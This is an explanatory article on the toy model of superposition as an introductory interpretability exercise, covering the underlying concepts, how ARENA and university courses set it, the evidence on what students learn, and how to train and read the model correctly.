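# Toy models of superposition as an introductory interpretability exercise

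## What superposition is and why it is taught with a toy model

In superposition, a layer of a neural network represents more properties of its input than the layer has dimensions. Many researchers suspect that large language models do this on a huge scale. If they do, nobody can understand such a model by examining its neurons one at a time, which is why superposition matters so much to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by working out what their internal parts compute. Newcomers to the field often learn about superposition by training a tiny network to compress a handful of artificial properties into fewer dimensions and recover them, then looking at how the network has arranged the properties. The exercise comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard.

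### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. For each input, a neuron outputs one number, its activation. It typically takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are.

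The activations of a layer with m neurons form a vector of m numbers in an m-dimensional space called the activation space, where each neuron is an axis. A direction in this space is any combination of neurons, such as 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. The dot product measures how far an activation vector points along a direction, and is computed by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Two directions at right angles, or orthogonal, have a dot product of zero, so a signal along one doesn't change the value measured along the other. For vectors of length one, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them.

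"Feature" is harder to define. In a real network it means a property of the input that researchers think the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or the fact that a text is in French. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and were not fully happy with any. If a feature is any function of the input, then an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car" counts as much as "cat" does. If it is a concept that humans understand, then anything a protein-folding model might have discovered that chemists have not is excluded. They settled loosely on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. The toy model avoids the difficulty because each feature is one coordinate of the input, and the experimenter knows its value from having generated it.

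3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, a series of mathematics lessons for a general audience, illustrates features as directions in a language model. In its hypothetical example, one direction represents the first name Michael, another, nearly perpendicular, represents the surname Jordan, and a third represents basketball.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some features have a neuron to themselves, but others share one. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the image-recognition network InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves in one orientation and to little else. They also described a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite this neuron as strongly as possible, they got cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that the neuron is not responding to some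 subtle visual quality that all three share.

Neurons with several meanings are called polysemantic, and they make a network hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

*Zoom In* also suggests how polysemantic neurons arise. One of the later layers of InceptionV1 has a neuron for cars, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than giving it a neuron of its own. So the network mixes cars and dogs together after it has already separated them. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and proposed that it saves neurons, because a later layer can still tell which one is present as long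 as cars and dogs do not appear together.

### The superposition hypothesis

The superposition hypothesis generalises that proposal. Under this hypothesis, a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, and gives each feature its own direction. The directions cannot all be orthogonal, so they are nearly orthogonal. Since there are more feature directions than neurons, not every direction can line up with its own neuron, so some neurons are polysemantic.

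Superposition causes interference. When one feature is active, any other feature whose direction overlaps its own also seems slightly active. Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons why a network might tolerate this. Most features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, so two overlapping features rarely interfere with each other. And a nonlinear function such as ReLU can remove a small false signal.

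A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of *nearly* orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. Two random directions in a thousand dimensions are usually close to orthogonal because their dot product is a sum of a thousand small terms, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. The typical cosine is about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Among ten thousand random directions in that space, ten times the number of dimensions, even the least orthogonal of the fifty million pairs will probably have a cosine below 0.2.

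Small overlaps still add up when many features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that if at most k of n features are active at a time, on the order of k² log n neurons are enough for a linear map to read all n features. The paper's lower bound nearly matches this. Because the required number of neurons grows only logarithmically with n, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, provided that k stays small.

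The toy exercise illustrates only part of this. Its networks often have two hidden dimensions, and five arrows spread evenly in a plane are far from orthogonal. Neighbouring arrows have a cosine of 0.31, and the remaining pairs have a cosine of −0.81. The toy model works because its features are rarely active and because it uses a ReLU. Students need the mathematics to see that a high-dimensional space has room for many nearly orthogonal directions, and they will miss this if they treat the five arrows as a small version of a language model's activation space.

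The superposition hypothesis builds on older ideas. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, recovers a long vector from a few measurements when most of the vector's entries are zero. Sparse coding, long used in neuroscience, learns a set of directions so that each observation can be described with only a few of them. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) found that the vector for a word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses (the garment, the drawn match, the physical act), and that sparse coding can approximately recover those sense vectors.

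### Four properties, two of them assumed

Elhage and colleagues distinguished four properties that a network's representations might have, each stricter than the one before:

1. Decomposability. One can describe the activations in terms of features, and what each feature means does not depend on the values of the others.
2. Linearity. Each feature i has a direction W_i, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature: x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …
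3. Non-superposition. The features do not outnumber the dimensions. The formal test is whether WᵀW, the table of dot products between all the feature directions, is an invertible matrix.
4. Basis alignment. Every feature direction lies along a single neuron. This only makes sense in a layer with a privileged basis, where something singles out the individual neurons, usually a nonlinear function that acts on each of them separately.

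They expected the first two to be widespread in real networks and the last two to hold only sometimes.

The toy model has the first two properties by construction. The experimenter builds its inputs as lists of separate features, and its hidden layer is a weighted sum of feature directions. The trained weights are therefore not evidence that networks represent features linearly, and finding out whether language models do requires experiments on language models. The toy model does test the third property, because training determines whether features share dimensions. The basic version can't test the fourth, basis alignment, because its hidden layer has no nonlinearity. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves the outputs unchanged, so individual hidden neurons have no special meaning. A later variant adds a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes basis alignment testable too.

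Read literally, the formal test for the third property implies that every toy model with more features than dimensions has superposition. In these models W has n columns and only m rows, with n larger than m, so WᵀW is never invertible. Even a network that stores two of five features at right angles and discards the other three would count. Elhage and colleagues plainly did not mean that, since they present such a network as the case without superposition. One can fix the test by counting only the features that the network represents, but then one needs a criterion for "represents".

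### A stricter definition in two parts

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, supply one, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt it for their survey of the subject. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions. The first is interference: the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other. The second is recoverability: a single decoder, meaning one function from the hidden vector back to the feature values, recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance ε. The measure of recovery for feature i is

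R²_i = 1 − (mean squared error on feature i) / (variance of feature i),

and it must be at least 1 − ε. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average.

The interference condition distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, which people often confuse with it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features, each stored on its own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, so both neurons become polysemantic. But the directions are still orthogonal, so the features don't interfere, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement. A polysemantic neuron is therefore a reason to suspect superposition, but doesn't prove it.

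Recoverability means that overlapping directions count as storage only if a decoder can get the values back out. How much it can recover depends on the decoder and the data. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case: two independent on/off features, each active with probability p, stored in one dimension along opposite directions. A decoder that reads positive hidden values as the first feature and negative values as the second goes wrong only when both features are active and cancel out. Its score is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.95 when p is 5% but only 0.57 when p is 30%. The best *linear* decoder scores 0.5 however rare the features are. Saying that these two features "are in superposition" is therefore incomplete without stating how often they are active, which decoder is allowed and how much error is acceptable.

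The definition is in one respect looser than the usual slogan, "more features than dimensions", because a set of features can meet it without outnumbering the dimensions. Anyone making the stronger claim still has to count the features. In the exercise, a plot of overlapping arrows checks only the first condition. To check the second, a student has to look at how well the network reconstructs its inputs.

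### Why a toy model

Before 2022, superposition was mostly a plausible explanation for polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they knew of no unambiguous demonstration of it in a neural network. It is hard to demonstrate in a language model because a researcher who proposes that a direction stands for a feature has no list of the true features to check against. Elhage and colleagues used artificial data, whose features were known, so they could show that their model really contained sparse features in superposition and that this was not just a convenient reading after the fact. They thought superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons would likely carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the geometric patterns they found.

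The model is attractive to teachers for the same reasons it was useful for research. With five features and two hidden dimensions, it has only ten weights and five biases, and the online walkthrough *Watching Superposition Emerge in a Toy Model* reproduces the main result with a model of about 30 lines of code. Because there are two hidden dimensions, a student can draw every feature direction as an arrow on a page and see the whole representation at once. Students can also check their answers against the known features and published results. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the original experiments before the paper came out, and the two from OpenAI remarked on how easy it was.

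In the simplest version of the exercise, the student generates random inputs of five features, each zero with a set probability and otherwise between 0 and 1. The network compresses the five values to two, then uses the same weights in reverse, plus a bias and a ReLU, to reconstruct the five. The loss penalises reconstruction errors more heavily for features the student has marked as important. The student trains several copies that differ only in how often the features are zero, and plots the five feature directions for each copy. When the features are never zero, the two most important ones sit at right angles and the other three are missing. When each is zero 80% of the time, four features appear as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, all five appear, arranged in a pentagon.

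## How courses set the exercise and what is known about learning from it

The fullest version of the exercise comes from ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a London bootcamp that trains people for technical work on AI safety. Callum McDougall created the bootcamp, which lasts four to five weeks and had run eight times by August 2026. Its exercises are free online, and many people work through them alone.

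### The ARENA exercise set

In 2024 the superposition set had six parts:

1. No privileged basis. Students build the basic toy model and vary how sparse the features are.
2. Correlated and anticorrelated features. They retrain it on features that tend to appear together, or tend not to.
3. Privileged basis. They change the model so that individual hidden neurons matter, and look at how a network can compute with features in superposition.
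4. Feature geometry. They use more hidden dimensions than anyone can draw, and study the shapes that the feature directions form.
5. Sparse autoencoders. They train a second network to find the feature directions from the hidden activations alone.
6. Double descent, as a bonus. They replicate a follow-up paper on why a network's error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again. The paper's suggestion is that the network first stores individual training examples in superposition and later switches to storing features.

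An earlier outline from November 2023, *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*, lists seven sets of exercises. It treats the first three as the core and the next two as interesting but less essential, and the last two cover sparse autoencoders. Each set has a label showing which earlier sets are required and which are only helpful.

The set has since moved. In 2024 it was number 1.3.1, directly before the main exercises on sparse autoencoders. A learner's log from August, *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026), lists it as number 1.5.4, grouped with exercises on other small models, such as one that adds numbers and one that plays the board game Othello. The order inside the set has changed too. *Superposition & toy models*, from arena-in-12-weeks, an unofficial course built on ARENA's material, puts the privileged basis second,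 then geometry and double descent, and sparse autoencoders fifth. Correlated features apparently no longer have their own section.

According to *New ARENA material*, an announcement from early 2026, the exercises on sparse autoencoders in language models have moved to two other sections, one on representations and one on circuits. Kaieda also reports that the README in ARENA's code repository describes everything in the interpretability chapter after the first two sets as optional. The course website doesn't make this distinction, and the README may be out of date. If the README is correct, students can finish the required interpretability material without training the toy model.

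ARENA's summer 2026 bootcamp spent only one week on interpretability, and superposition was one of eleven topics listed for that week.

The exercise requires little mathematics. Kaieda recommends knowing Python and enough linear algebra to explain in words what a dot product and a matrix product do, and found that no proofs were necessary. The hard part was keeping track of array shapes. ARENA's code trains several copies of the toy model at once, so one array can have separate axes for the copy, the example and the feature. arena-in-12-weeks advises pairs of students to keep asking each other which axis is which. The models are small enough to train on an ordinary laptop processor.

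Each ARENA set comes as two notebooks that run in a web browser. One has gaps for the student to fill, with hints and automatic tests, and the other has the solutions and expected output. The tests check whether a function returns the right numbers, so a student can pass all of them without being able to explain why five arrows form a pentagon.

### From Anthropic's notebook to exercises

McDougall started from the notebook that Anthropic released with the paper. In his earliest version, he deleted a few lines from each block of code and asked students to put them back. Later versions differed more from the notebook.

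He builds an exercise set by first reproducing the results, usually over one intense weekend, and writing explanations to himself as he goes. Then he goes back through the notebook as if he were a student. Whatever he had to understand to write a piece of code becomes a learning objective, and anything that got him stuck is likely to become a hint. He splits the code so that each exercise tests one idea.

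Anthropic's notebook calculated feature dimensionality, the fraction of a hidden dimension that a feature occupies, inside a plotting function, so people could run the notebook and see the plot without working through the calculation. McDougall thought the concept was worth understanding, so he made the calculation a separate exercise. A student who writes the function has to work out what it means for features to share a dimension, which is easy to skip when only reading the plot.

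He also wants every section to end with a satisfying result, ideally a plot or some output from a language model, rather than a passed test. This is good for motivation, and the toy model is unusually well suited to it. The drawback is that the pentagon is a famous picture, so a student who gets one knows that the code works, but not whether they could have predicted the result.

AI coding assistants make that gap wider. An assistant can write the whole toy model, so a finished notebook is now weak evidence of understanding. ARENA used to advise students to fill in the exercises without assistants. *New ARENA material* instead suggests that more people use language models to move faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. It argues that a tested notebook still has advantages over working from a paper with an assistant, including exercises about how such work can fail. In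 one of the newer sets, students have to find out why an experiment failed. The toy model exercise could use more of this. Assistants can also help students learn. Kaieda asked one why an implementation was correct and used it to set up experiments that go beyond the exercises.

### What the short route leaves out

When McDougall expanded the material in October 2024, he advised most people to take the next set instead of the full one. The next set is mainly about sparse autoencoders and opens with a shortened version of the toy model, which keeps the basic model and the sparse autoencoder but drops most of the rest, including geometry and double descent. He added that people in a hurry to work on real language models could probably skip even the shortened version. According to arena-in-12-weeks, the 2026 set has similar guidance for people short of time, which is to do the first and fifth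 sections and look briefly at the second.

There is a good case for this, because students get sooner to the tools that researchers use on language models, and because geometry is the part that Elhage and colleagues were least confident would carry over to real networks.

But the short route also removes the dimensionality exercise that McDougall had separated out. The calculation in that exercise works in any number of dimensions, while arrows can be drawn only in two or three. Without it, students' only picture of superposition is the pentagon, which is a poor guide to a space with thousands of dimensions.

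Leaving out the privileged basis is arguably worse, because the basic model can't show polysemantic neurons, which superposition was proposed to explain. A student who does only the first and fifth sections learns about superposition without seeing them. The brief look at the second section is well worth taking, and someone with a spare afternoon would probably gain more from working through it fully than from the geometry.

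There is also a case for including the original second part, on correlation. The basic exercise makes features independent, but McDougall expects most features in real models to be anticorrelated, because a passage of text contains only a few of the features that a language model might represent.

### Universities, short courses and self-study

Universities mostly use the paper as reading. In spring 2026, a course on large language models at the University of Chicago assigned it for a session on superposition and sparse autoencoders, together with two papers that apply sparse autoencoders to language models. Students take short quizzes on the readings at the start of lectures. The course also has three assignments, but the public schedule doesn't give their subjects.

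*Week 6* from MAIA, a student group at MIT, lists the paper under further reading, after the core and recommended readings. Its learning objectives cover newer methods and what researchers have learned about frontier models by using them, but not superposition.

Stanford's first course devoted to mechanistic interpretability, CS221M, also ran in spring 2026. Its schedule has no session on superposition. The interactive notebooks belong to sessions on topics such as probing, steering and causal mediation, the study of which internal components carry an effect from input to output. Students could still work on the toy model in the final project, which is worth 75% of the grade. For the project, they re-implement one key figure from a published paper and explain the motivation, methods and analysis behind it, according to Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*. Graders consider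 whether another student could follow the explanation. An ARENA student, by contrast, can reproduce a figure without explaining it to anyone.

Three students at Cambridge presented the paper's main results as a poster in the 2022–23 academic year. The poster covered the phase diagrams, the geometric shapes, and the paper's argument that superposition makes networks easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input.

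BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has participants spend four weeks on a project of their own, and several have chosen superposition. Joe Emerson outlined research on how the toy model develops during training. Topper's *Polysemanticity vs Superposition* tried to reconcile two competing definitions of superposition, a conflict that students may not notice if they only run the code. Stringer built a small course of notebooks, *Unravelling Superposition*, and was runner-up for an education prize. The course has a separate section for policy specialists, who are unlikely to train models themselves.

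*Welcome to my AI safety project* describes a larger change to the exercise, which replaces the artificial features with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. This makes the exercise feel more like real machine learning, but it loses the main advantage of the toy model, because nobody knows the true features of a handwritten digit and the student can no longer set how often each one appears.

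People studying alone have done the exercise in other ways. One learner spent the spring of 2024 replicating every plot in the paper by Elhage and colleagues, and published the notebook. *Demonstrating Superposition* builds the model in C using only the standard library, with the gradients worked out by hand. Its video shows a network settling on a worse arrangement than the best one available. This is useful to see early, because a student who trains a single model and gets a lopsided figure may otherwise conclude that the theory is wrong or the code is broken.

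*Toy Model of Superposition* runs in a browser and requires no coding. Users choose the number of features and hidden dimensions, how often features are active, how fast importance falls from one feature to the next, and whether the output has a ReLU, then train the model and look at its weights. All three presets have 20 features and five hidden dimensions. The first is linear with very sparse features, the second has a ReLU with features that are always active, and the third has a ReLU with very sparse features. The third differs from each of the others in only one setting, so comparing them shows that superposition here needs both the ReLU and sparsity, and shows it more briefly than most of the longer courses do.

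### Evidence of learning

No published study seems to have measured what students learn from this exercise. The nearest evidence is ARENA's own surveys, in which participants rate themselves out of ten before and after the bootcamp. The reports on ARENA 6.0, ARENA 7.0 and ARENA 8.0 give these averages:

| Cohort | Participants | Skill in interpretability | Confidence in identifying circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
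| ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 4.2 to 7.9 |
| ARENA 7.0, January 2026 | 29 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.2 to 8.7 |
| ARENA 8.0, summer 2026 | 26 | 3.7 to 6.3 | 4.3 to 7.9 |

Participants clearly felt that they had learned a lot about interpretability. The figures are very weak evidence of what they learned about superposition, because they cover a whole week of topics, there is no comparison group, and neither of the two questions mentions the toy model. The ARENA 6.0 report is also inconsistent, giving the starting score for interpretability as 3.4 in one place and 3.7 in another.

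Several ARENA participants in the summer of 2026 found the interpretability week more intense than the rest, and some said that they and others had got through only about half of the intended material. To find out what bootcamp students learned from the superposition exercises, one would first need to know how many reached them.

ARENA's organisers have known about the limits of self-rating for years. In *ARENA 2.0*, their report on the 2023 bootcamp, O'Rourke and McDougall reported that participants gave the interpretability chapter a median of 9 out of 10 for both intellectual challenge and structure. They also wrote that they wanted ways to test learning without relying on self-reports, including a standard way to judge the depth of understanding in final projects. Later reports still rely mostly on surveys.

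A test for this exercise would be fairly easy to write, because the experimenter knows the right answers. Students could rank several networks by sparsity from their trained weights, predict what will happen to the least important feature if it becomes ten times more important, and say which properties of a representation the trained weights are evidence for. A student who answers that the toy model shows networks storing features as directions has missed that the experimenter built this into the model.

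### Predicting first, and mistaking the model for its target

Research on science teaching offers some guidance, though none of it concerns neural networks. *Classroom Demonstrations* (Crouch et al., 2004) compared ways of showing experiments to physics students. Students who only watched a demonstration understood the underlying ideas no better than those who never saw it, but students who had to predict the outcome first understood them significantly better.

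The toy model suits this approach because a student can write down how many arrows will appear, and at what angles, before training each copy. But the courses tend to reveal the answer. For example, arena-in-12-weeks tells students in advance that they should see a pentagon, and most will have seen the picture in the paper anyway. A prediction is more useful when the picture doesn't already show the answer.

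arena-in-12-weeks' *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, another version of the same course, happens to contain a good candidate. A short program fixes five feature directions in a regular pentagon, with no training and no bias, and calculates what comes out. With one feature fully active, the output for that feature is 1, and its two neighbours each show a false 0.31. The student can then switch on two features that are not neighbours. Many people would expect two strong signals and some noise. In fact each active feature comes out at only 0.19, while the feature between them, which is absent, comes out at 0.62. The average squared error is about nine times larger than before. A student who has committed to a guess is likely to remember why this arrangement only works when features are rarely active together.

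For *Understanding Models and Their Use in Science* (1991), Grosslight and colleagues interviewed school students and experts. The students tended to think of a scientific model as a physical copy of the real thing, whereas the experts saw it as something people construct to test ideas. ARENA's participants are adults, many with research degrees, so they may not make the same mistake. But the toy model makes a similar mistake easy because it is itself a neural network. Unlike a plastic model of an atom, which is obviously not an atom, a small network that stores five features in two dimensions really does have superposition, so participants could easily assume that a language model has it in the same form.

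Teaching materials sometimes encourage readers to generalize from toy models to large ones. In *Toy Models*, a chapter of an online textbook, Tsugrii (2025) tells learners at the outset that insights from such small systems "transfer remarkably well" to models with billions of parameters. The original paper is much more careful about which of its results should transfer. arena-in-12-weeks guards against overgeneralizing by having students fill in a table that lists, for each small model they study, the proposed mechanism, the supporting measurement and the limit of the evidence. For the toy model, a good entry under limits would be that the experimenter chose the features, made them independent and required the hidden layer to add them up.

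## Building, training and reading the model

### Generating the data

Students start with a function that generates the training data. Each example is a list of n numbers, one per feature. The function sets each number to zero with probability S and otherwise draws it uniformly between 0 and 1. It draws each feature independently, so knowing that one is active doesn't help predict the others.

Elhage and colleagues based this design on three beliefs about real networks. The first is that most features are rare, so S is usually high. For example, most words in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. The second is that there are far more useful features than neurons, so n is larger than m. The third is that some features are more useful than others, so each feature has an importance I_i. A detector for floppy ears helps a lot in telling dog breeds apart, while another detector might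 barely improve the result. Elhage and colleagues called the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and thought an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural.

When sparsity is high, most inputs are all zeros. If five features are each active 10% of the time, 59% of inputs are all zeros. If twenty features are each active 0.1% of the time, 98% are, and a batch of 1,024 examples contains any given feature about once. This makes models slow to train on very sparse data.

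### The network and its loss

The network has two steps:

h = Wx
x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has m rows and n columns, and column i is the feature direction W_i. Multiplying by W adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its value, to give the hidden vector h. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each feature direction. Written out for a single feature, the output is

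x'_i = ReLU( ‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i )

where ‖W_i‖ is the length of the feature direction. The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is the interference from all the others. If the direction has length 1 and there is no interference and no bias, an active feature comes out exactly as it went in.

If the network doesn't store feature i, the bias b_i can supply the feature's average value, which is the best available guess. If the network does store it, a slightly negative bias can cancel small false signals. The ReLU removes negative interference, which makes sharing dimensions worthwhile. For comparison, students also train a linear model, which is the same network without the ReLU.

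The loss is the squared error weighted by importance, added up over features and examples:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

Like ARENA's code, the version below has an extra array dimension for copies of the model, each of which has its own feature probability p:

```
# sizes: B examples per batch, c copies, n features, m hidden dimensions
# W is (c, m, n), b is (c, n), p is (c, 1), importance is (n)

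for each training step:
    active = random(B, c, n) < p               # which features are on
    x      = active * random(B, c, n)          # their values
    h      = sum over n of W[c,m,n] * x[B,c,n]       # gives (B, c, m)
    out    = sum over m of W[c,m,n] * h[B,c,m] + b   # gives (B, c, n)
    out    = max(out, 0)                       # omit for the linear model
    error  = importance * (x - out)^2
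    loss   = sum over c and n, mean over B, of error
    change W and b slightly to reduce loss
```

The copies share no weights, so reducing their total loss trains each one exactly as if it were alone. Adding the losses is better than averaging them, because with plain gradient descent, averaging would shrink every copy's steps as the number of copies grew.

Courses usually use a library to compute the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The browser version, *Toy Model of Superposition*, uses AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, but plain gradient descent also works. The C program in *Demonstrating Superposition* uses it with batches of 1,024 and processes 10,000 batches in about ten seconds.

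Researchers still use almost the same setup at much larger sizes. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained models with 10,000 features for 30,000 steps. They made all features equally important and drew each active feature's value from between 0 and 2.

### Reading the trained weights

With two hidden dimensions, students can plot the columns of W as arrows. With more, they can print the n-by-n table WᵀW, whose entries are the coefficients in the formula for x'_i. Unlike the entries of W, these don't depend on an arbitrary rotation. The diagonal entry for feature i is the strength of the feature's own signal. The off-diagonal entry in row i and column j is the false signal in output i when feature j is fully active.

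A network without superposition is easy to recognise. Elhage and colleagues show one with n = 20 and m = 5, with features ordered from most to least important. The first five diagonal entries of WᵀW are one, and every other entry is zero. The bias is zero for the five stored features and equals the feature's average value for each of the rest. That average is p/2, so it is 0.5 for features that are always active and 0.05 for features active 10% of the time.

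For larger models, two numbers per feature summarise the table. The length ‖W_i‖ measures whether the network represents the feature at all, and is near 1 if it does and near 0 if it doesn't. It can be somewhat above 1, because a longer arrow makes up for a negative bias. The other number measures whether the feature shares its direction:

Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The sum is 0 if every other feature is orthogonal to feature i. At 1 or above, some combination of the other features can activate direction i as strongly as feature i does. Some simple arrangements of arrows of length 1 give these values:

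| Arrangement | Length | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| A dimension of its own | 1 | 0 |
| One of an antipodal pair | 1 | 1 |
| One of a regular pentagon | 1 | 1.5 |
| Two features along the same direction | 1 | 1 |

An antipodal pair of features gets the same score as two features that point in the same direction, because squaring removes the sign. The model can separate the antipodal features when only one is active, because the other receives a negative signal that the ReLU sets to zero, but it can't separate two features that point the same way. Only the WᵀW table distinguishes the two cases, so it is worth reading alongside the summary.

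It's also important to check a feature's length before its sharing score. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) gives a test case with three features in two dimensions. Two have their own axes, and the third has the vector (0.000001, 0.000001), so the network has effectively dropped it. Its sharing score is still 1, because the score rescales the vector to unit length, and the rescaled vector overlaps both of the others.

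In this example, the original feature dimensionality formula gives the dropped feature a score of almost exactly zero. Bal's formula leaves out the rescaling, so it scores the same feature as a full dimension. Bal argued from this score that feature dimensionality can fail to detect a dropped feature, but the error comes from the altered formula. Checking the lengths, as Bal recommends, is still a good habit.

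Guo and colleagues count the stored features with the participation ratio, (Σ‖W_i‖²)² / Σ‖W_i‖⁴. If k features have equal lengths and the rest have length zero, the ratio equals k. For example, feature lengths of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 give 2. A ratio above m means some directions must overlap.

### What the standard runs show

Students remember the run with five features and two hidden dimensions, which goes from two arrows to two opposite pairs to a pentagon. The larger runs are better evidence because they have more features to compare and a linear model as a baseline.

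The main setup has 20 features, five hidden dimensions and importance 0.7^i, so the least important feature has about 1/900 the weight of the most important. The feature probability p ranges from 1 down to 0.001. The linear model stores the five most important features at every sparsity, if training gets close enough to the best solution. The ReLU output model does the same when the features are always active, but stores more than five as they become rarer. The less important features share dimensions first, initially in antipodal pairs, while the most important ones keep their own dimensions. At the sparsest settings, every stored feature shares dimensions with others, some of the interference is positive, and negative biases appear.

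Elhage and colleagues repeated this with 80 features and 20 hidden dimensions and got essentially the same result. They changed the importance from 0.7^i to 0.9^i. With 0.7^i, the last of the 80 features would have counted for less than a trillionth of the first, and most of the features would have had almost no effect on training.

Bal ran a similar model with 32 features, eight hidden dimensions and features active 5% of the time. It stored 22 features well and dropped the ten least important almost completely. The code doesn't specify this cutoff. Students often expect a network that is short of space to store every feature a little worse, so this is a good result to have them predict.

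These runs support the same conclusion as the browser version's presets, that superposition here needs both the ReLU and sparsity. Overlapping arrows in the plots do not always indicate superposition. Students can test this by giving the linear model five equally important features and two dimensions. Many different arrangements are then equally good, and the student will usually see five shorter, overlapping arrows that look like a messy pentagon.

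But the network stores no more than before. At the best solution, each feature's recovery score R²_i equals its squared length, and the five scores add up to exactly 2. An arrangement that stores two features perfectly and drops three has the same total, so only the reconstruction error reveals the messy pentagon.

### How training goes wrong

A model with two hidden dimensions is the easiest to draw but unusually hard to train. Elhage and colleagues found it much harder to optimise than even a model with three, so to get clean results they trained each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. A likely reason for the difficulty is that two arrows in a plane can't swap places without one passing through the other's direction or shrinking to nothing, whereas in three dimensions they can go around each other. With code that trains many copies at once, the student can easily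 give several copies the same p and different random starting weights, then plot the best one. The failed copies are also useful, because comparing their losses shows how much worse each of the other arrangements is.

*Demonstrating Superposition* gives an example of a poor result from a model with 32 features, two hidden dimensions and importance 0.9^i. The five most important features, numbered 0 to 4, quickly form a pentagon. Features 5, 6 and 7 then begin to grow, and feature 7 takes the sixth place even though it is the least important of the three. Swapping features 5 and 7 would lower the loss. The post suggests that features 5 and 6 happened to start near more important neighbours, while feature 7 was next to the relatively weak feature 4 and could push it aside.

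The program calculates the gradient incorrectly, which makes it less certain that the network was stuck in a local minimum, an arrangement that no small change can improve. The direction W_i affects output i and, when feature i is active, every other output through the hidden vector. The code leaves out this second effect. For example, if two equally important features share one dimension, with weights 1 and 0.5 and no bias, and only the first is active, with value 1, then the second output is a false 0.5. Reducing the first weight would shrink this error. With the program's loss, which includes a factor of one half, the correct gradient for the first weight is 0.25, but the code gives 0. Anyone who works out the gradient by hand should check it by changing a weight slightly and measuring how the loss changes.

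Stopping training too early can make a network look like a successful demonstration of superposition when it isn't one. Bal trained models with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension. After 1,500 steps, about 8% of the features seemed to be in superposition when features were active 5% of the time, and 82% when they were active 1% of the time. After 8,000 steps, none were. Rare features appear in few batches, so their directions take longer to settle. Every student could include this control, because its correct result is known and it takes little extra time.

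A falling loss doesn't show that a sparse model has trained well. A network that ignores its input and always outputs each feature's average has an error of p/3 − p²/4 per feature, before weighting by importance. This is 0.031 when p is 0.1 and 0.00033 when p is 0.001, about 90 times smaller. Dividing each feature's error by its variance, as R² does, lets students compare copies with different sparsities.

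Other problems come from combining tutorials that use different conventions. In the original paper, S is the chance that a feature is off. Tsugrii uses S for the chance that it is on, and makes each feature either 0 or 1. S = 0.01 therefore means that features are almost always active in the original paper but almost never active in Tsugrii's version. A student who mixes them up will see superposition appear at the wrong end of the plot. The example code in *Superposition & toy models* also gives W one row per feature instead of one column, so its table of dot products is WWᵀ rather than WᵀW. A student can spot the wrong product by its shape, because the table should have as many rows as there are features.

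*Watching Superposition Emerge in a Toy Model* describes the ReLU as being between the encoder and the decoder, which would be a different model. Hidden values could then never be negative, so a hidden dimension couldn't store one feature as a positive value and another as a negative one. The walkthrough also reports that five hidden dimensions hold only about four always-active features. A well-trained ReLU output model should hold five, so a student who gets four should check where the ReLU is and whether the model has finished training.

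### Independent replications

The basic results are very unlikely to come from a bug. Elhage and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment on the work, and several reproduced parts of it with their own code, written from the description in an early draft.

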